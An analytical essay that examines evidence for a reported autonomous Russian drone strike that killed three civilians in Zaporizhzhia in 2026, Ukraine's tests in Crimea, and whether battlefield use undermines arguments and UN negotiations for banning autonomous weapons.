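Ukraine says Russia began testing autonomous AI drones in Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. On 3 July, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that AI-enabled Molniya drones were flying over the city in large numbers and might evade conventional drone detectors, many of which work by picking up radio signals.

On 6 July a group of about six Molniya drones approached. One was flying towards a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded, scattering shrapnel. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, died in hospital. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, also died of their injuries, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026).

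The New York Times reported on 24 August that Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators judged the drone to have been fully autonomous. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary by an independent Russian news outlet, gives their reasons, which are not equally strong:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. If so, nobody could steer them by radio or call them off. A drone that simply flies to fixed coordinates does not need such an antenna either.
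- None of the drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. Drones on an optical fibre are silent too, so this adds only a little to the missing antennas.
- Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the company recognised its product from photographs and denied selling it in Russia, though resellers offer it widely. The computer is a civilian product for robots and machine vision. It makes target recognition possible but does not prove it.
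- The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could read what was on it. They found images of the terrain, which would help the drone stay on course, and code that they said identified the kinds of object it was trained to recognise and attack. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, likewise emphasises the readable code.

The code is the most important of these because it alone bears directly on who chose the target. The investigators concluded from the code and the other evidence that a person had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where software would pick the final target. They believe the software had picked the propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building on the way.

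All of the investigators belonged to one side in the war. Reporters from The New York Times saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers, but the remains of the drone that killed three people do not appear in their article. There is therefore good independent evidence that Russia was flying drones with these computers on board, but less for the account of what that drone did in its last seconds. The evidence is still stronger than it is for the Kargu-2, which a crew could also fly by hand.

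People decided to send the explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, which makes the strike harder to place on the scale. If the station was the target, a person chose it, and the software only decided which part to hit. That is close to terminal guidance, except that no operator watched the approach or locked onto anything. If the propane tanks were the target, the software chose them without approval, and the drone meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. The second description fits the investigators' account better, because the drone was searching for a kind of object. However, the software seems to have had a very small area in which to choose.

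There is also no sign that the software selected the three people who died. The drone killed them when it crashed into a wall short of the tanks. A pilot might have hit the same wall, but might also have seen people nearby and turned away, which was impossible here.

Much of the coverage was less careful. Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, calls the drone "entirely AI-led", which leaves out the person who set its destination. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, calls it the first of its kind, which would be wrong if Kokhanovskyy's account of 2024 is true. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, makes the more limited claim that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a person in the loop. Bondar similarly describes the first documented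 case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system caused civilian deaths. Bondar's April study had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but those may have been injuries rather than deaths.

### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

Ukraine is working on the same capability. In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-annexed Crimea. Meduza wrote on 24 August that there were no reports of deaths from these attacks.

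A recent minister's admission about Ukraine's own forces is better evidence that the tests exist than an accusation against an enemy would be. It is weak evidence of how well the systems work, since Ukraine has reason to advertise its technology. The lack of reported deaths means little when the attacks take place in territory that Russia controls. It is also unclear what kinds of target the software may choose or how large an area it may search.

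### What is in wide use, and what is unknown

Piloted drones and terminal guidance are widely used. AI-enhanced drones were still a small part of Ukraine's supply in 2024, when its forces began buying 10,000 of them, about one for every 200 drones the country built that year. Meduza wrote in August 2026 that machine vision had so far been used at scale only to lock onto a target an operator had already chosen.

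Autonomous target selection is still experimental on both sides, but experimental use can be frequent. Russia sent the drones at Zaporizhzhia in waves, and seems willing to test them on a city. The evidence is best for the later V2Us and the Molniyas of 2026. There is reasonable evidence that the Crimea tests took place, and thin evidence for the Saker Scout and the trial near Chasiv Yar.

Nobody outside the two armies knows how many of these drones they have launched or how often the software picks the wrong object, so outsiders cannot check whether the drones endanger civilians more than piloted ones do. As of early December 2026, the Zaporizhzhia strike appears to be the best-documented case, but there may have been later ones that neither army has disclosed. If a drone destroys itself over enemy territory without sending a signal, even its own crew may be unsure what it attacked.

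## Whether use on the battlefield defeats the argument for a ban

The evidence from Libya and Ukraine suggests a simple argument against a preemptive ban:

1. A preemptive ban has to come before armies use the weapon.
2. Armies have already used autonomous weapons.
3. The case for banning autonomous weapons depends on the ban being preemptive.

The three premises would end the case for a ban if all were true, but the first is true only in one sense of "preemptive", and the third leaves out most of the reasons supporters give.

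### Which deadline has passed

If a ban must come before a weapon's development to count as preemptive, it is much too late for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, put American spending on research into these weapons at $18 billion between 2016 and 2020. The ban on blinding lasers would fail this test as well, because it also came after development had begun.

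If a ban has to come before first use, whether it is too late depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* uses a definition close to the American one and counts even mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, since a mine explodes without anyone deciding to attack the person or ship that sets it off. States first restricted sea mines in 1907, so on this definition it was too late to ban the whole class preemptively long before the present debate began. It is probably also too late for a preemptive ban on only those drones that use AI to choose targets. The Zaporizhzhia strike and Ukraine's admitted tests in Crimea are enough to show this, whatever happened in Libya.

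A ban before widespread use is still possible. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists as saying that drones have struck targets independently in select instances but have not been widely rolled out. Activists have an interest in saying so, but their claim fits the evidence from Ukraine, where the software in wide use only follows a target that a pilot has chosen. However, nobody has said how many attacks would make use widespread, so campaigners can keep moving the deadline back, and opponents can declare at any time that it has passed.

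### Reasons that do not depend on timing

Battlefield use does not weaken two of the main objections to autonomous weapons. One is about accountability. Crootof (2015) warned in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that these weapons may do things for which existing international criminal law can hold nobody responsible. The other is about dignity. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey argue in Asia Times that only humans can understand what it means to respect another person's dignity, so humans must make any decision to end a life.

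The Zaporizhzhia strike suggests that the accountability gap is sometimes narrow. Whoever sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city made a decision that a court could judge, whatever the software did afterwards. The gap would be wider for a drone that searched a large area and attacked something its crew had never considered.

Trabucco and Heller reject the dignity objection. They argue that if machines come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, a ban would mean accepting more deaths so that humans can do the killing. They point out that soldiers make many mistakes. Friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War, and misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. They also cite the roboticist Ron Arkin, who expects that a machine with no fear for its survival could wait and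 gather information where a frightened soldier would shoot.

One of their examples is a group of women cutting grass with metal sickles where enemy forces have attacked before. To spare them, an attacker must recognise civilian clothes, see that the women are not digging a defensive position, and tell a sickle from a rifle. Soldiers may do badly at this, partly because people holding guns are more likely to see guns in other people's hands, according to experiments.

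Trabucco and Heller admit that nobody has systematically compared soldiers with machines, so they have shown only that machines might do better one day. The dignity objection can hold even if machines do better, though Trabucco and Heller write that it assumes they never will. Someone can want a human jury even if software would convict fewer innocent people, and can object to machines that kill on similar grounds. But following such a principle could lead to more deaths, which is a serious objection to a ban whenever it is adopted.

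Prevention is the only reason for a ban that battlefield use weakens. The ICRC argues that every army could comply with the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers because none had fielded the weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have this advantage, because they have already been fielded.

### The practical objection

Armies also learn how useful a weapon is by using it in battle. In 1995 the Pentagon found no military need for blinding lasers, so giving them up was easy. An army that has won battles with a weapon will be much less willing to renounce it.

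Crootof made a version of this objection in reply to Human Rights Watch's 2015 memorandum, well before the headlines about Libya. Crootof drew on two studies of past attempts at regulation to list twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. Several are about military value, such as the weapon being ineffective or easy to replace, and armies not having integrated it into their forces. Others are about the harm the weapon does and the public's reaction to it. It also helps if the ban is narrow and clear, and if other states can detect violations.

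Crootof thought autonomous weapons clearly met just one condition for a successful ban, an active public campaign. Armies already had these weapons, which could react faster than people and go where a person would not survive. They could be used lawfully, and it would be hard to tell when someone had broken a ban. With lasers, by contrast, states knew exactly what they were giving up and could dazzle enemies instead of blinding them.

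Autonomous weapons have become more useful to armies, which makes a ban harder. But their effects are also better understood, and campaigners can now cite a real case, the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. Detection is still a problem. Investigators learned a lot about the Zaporizhzhia drone because its computer was not encrypted, and Russia could easily encrypt the next one.

The best evidence of military value is the success rates reported from Ukraine, but these are mainly for terminal guidance, in which software only locks on to a target a person has already chosen. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes such software, so an army could accept the ICRC's proposals and keep most of this advantage. There are no comparable figures for autonomous target selection, but jamming still gives armies a reason to want it.

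Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, agree that military value matters most and that widely deployed weapons tend to resist regulation. Still, they call it "oversimplified" to suggest that states can never ban a useful weapon. In their view, fear that the enemy will respond in kind is what restrains armies in wartime. Russia and Ukraine each have reason to fear the other's autonomous drones, but so far this has not stopped either from testing its own.

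### What happened to earlier rules

An early, narrow rule against exploding bullets helped states to ban expanding bullets, which its drafters had not foreseen. In 1868, 19 states renounced small exploding bullets, but only in wars among themselves, which left Britain free to use them in its colonies. Britain later developed the expanding "dum-dum" bullet, which did not explode but caused similar wounds, and critics accused Britain of breaking the spirit of the 1868 declaration. Other states prohibited expanding bullets in 1899, and Britain accepted the ban in 1907.

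The attempt to ban air bombardment went worse. In 1899 states prohibited dropping explosives from balloons for five years, when balloons were of little use for bombing. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress with aircraft and opposed renewing the ban. Britain, which had refused to join the first ban, now supported an extension because it feared for its naval supremacy. In 1911 an Italian pilot carried out the first bombing from an aeroplane, in Libya, and by the end of the First World War all the main belligerents had bombed cities. Lawyers drafted new rules in 1923 that never became binding, although the League of Nations invoked them to condemn the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s. States did not formally agree on rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977.

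An early rule that fails can still give later negotiators something to build on, but this one did little for the people bombed in the meantime. The 1907 vote also supports the practical objection, because the ban lapsed once the weapon began to work. Britain's change of mind shows that a weapon's promise can also lead a state that expects to be its victim to favor a ban.

Other bans came after armies had used a weapon on a large scale. Human Rights Watch, which relied on the laser precedent in 2015, based a 2026 essay on these cases instead. States followed the 1925 prohibition of poison gas with a fuller ban in 1993, which 193 countries have now ratified. They banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, largely because of extensive evidence of the harm these weapons did to civilians.

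The landmine ban took several attempts. CCW states restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, but most countries still thought the rules inadequate and agreed on a complete ban in 1997. The ICRC credits that treaty with vastly reducing the number of victims.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Since 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have also left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, and Ukraine has declared that it is suspending its obligations. These departures and Ukraine's suspension are stronger evidence for the practical objection than the refusal of states that never joined, because these countries had accepted the ban and changed their minds when invasion seemed more likely. They also suggest that a late ban is most likely to lose members when a dangerous neighbour stays outside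 it.

### From a ban to two tiers

Supporters of a treaty have treated evidence of use as a reason to hurry. In its response to the Libya report, Stop Killer Robots warned that the technology "is here now and is being used without regulation". It quoted the UN Panel but left out the remotely piloted drones the Panel had named as an alternative, which made the claim about autonomous weapons look firmer than it was. At the Geneva conference in November 2026, Brazil's delegate also described the weapons as "already in use" and said states were late in making rules.

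The Libya statement asked for "prohibitions and regulations", not for a ban on every autonomous weapon. This is the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC proposes to prohibit two kinds:

- weapons whose behaviour and effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain
- weapons that target people directly

Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. Limits would also apply to how long the weapons operate, how large an area they cover and how many attacks they make. As far as feasible, a person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

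A Harpy searching for an air-defence radar in an empty area might meet these conditions. If the investigators are right, the Zaporizhzhia drone would not, because its software was looking for propane tanks in a city and nobody could call it off.

The dates do not show that Libya forced supporters to give up on a total ban. The ICRC published its recommendations in May 2021, two months after the UN report and in the same month as the first prominent articles about it. But the recommendations followed ICRC studies of ethics and human control from 2018 and 2019, and Crootof had suggested in 2015 that states might regulate what they would not prohibit. A likelier reason for the two tiers is that the broad definition includes the guns that defend warships against missiles, and navies were never going to give up those guns.

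The ICRC has also changed how it describes the laser ban. The body of its position paper, first published in October 2025, says that states prohibited the lasers "before their development or use on the battlefield". A summary added to a later edition says that states did so before the weapons were "widely developed and used". The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, written for the 2026 conference, says that states prohibited the lasers "before their use became widespread". This last version best fits the record of prototypes and scattered injuries, and it is the only one of the three that lets the ICRC present the laser ban as a model for weapons that armies are already using.

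### How opponents read the evidence

The United States would largely let each state control its own weapons under existing law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Its recent objections have little to do with the battlefield. In November 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a related UN resolution on military AI, though the United States had supported a similar one a year earlier. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation feared a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology. That objection would apply even if no army had ever used an autonomous weapon.

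The way armies use autonomous weapons gives opponents of a ban some support for relying on existing law. The ICRC itself says that armies typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and with an operator watching. But it argues that the rules are too unclear to keep use within these limits. Under existing law, commanders are expected to judge each attack in its context. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, so they would have to judge in advance every strike it might make. States disagree about what limits this implies.

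Supporters and opponents of a ban can both cite the Zaporizhzhia strike. If the petrol station was a civilian object, existing law already forbade attacking it, and Russia might ignore a new treaty too. The ICRC's proposals would at least make the station's status irrelevant, because they would forbid any use of such a drone near civilians.

Some academics argue that autonomous weapons are inevitable, since parts are getting cheaper and no country can risk falling behind. Schwarz and Dorsey reply that an enemy's conduct does not release a state from its legal obligations. This is legally correct, but it will not reassure a government that expects to lose a war without these weapons. They also suggest that binding rules are inevitable because they are necessary, but states often fail to agree on rules they need. A better reply is that states may still be able to limit the use of autonomous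 weapons even if they cannot prevent it entirely. Iraq and Syria used chemical weapons after states had banned them, but most armies have not used them.

### The vote of 2025 and the Geneva conference

On 6 November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Support for a treaty is weaker than these votes suggest. The resolution only asked CCW members to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Two months earlier, just 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the existing draft.

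When the CCW conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, some 100 states supported binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Russia first blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights. A clear majority still supported a proposal that week to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates then weakened the text. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but gives a detailed account of the drafts. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night, the majority gave up the word "protocol" and offered an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument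 that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

States finally agreed that by 2028 they would "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, but they did not settle whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short.

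### Battlefield use or the consensus rule?

The consensus rule was the immediate reason negotiations did not begin, since a majority vote would probably have started them. But the same rule did not prevent the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, after the United States dropped its opposition. The rule blocks a treaty only when a state is determined to use it, so explaining the failure requires knowing why Russia refused and why the United States did not want binding rules either.

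Battlefield success may partly explain the resistance to a ban from Russia, which has put more effort than most countries into drones that find their own targets. But there is no direct evidence of this. Løvold reports only that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Crootof observed in 2015 that most states developing autonomous weapons were uninterested in a ban or opposed to one, so the resistance is older than the war in Ukraine.

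Ukraine is the hardest case for the view that battlefield use explains the result. It depends heavily on drones and has tested autonomous target selection in Crimea, yet the Guardian listed it among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Ukraine may have given up little by taking this position, since Russia was likely to block a protocol anyway and a two-tier treaty would let Ukraine keep terminal guidance. The list is also rough, since the same article counts France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding law, though both had joined a call for negotiations in October. Even so, Russia and Ukraine took different positions in Geneva although they have been testing similar weapons in the same war.
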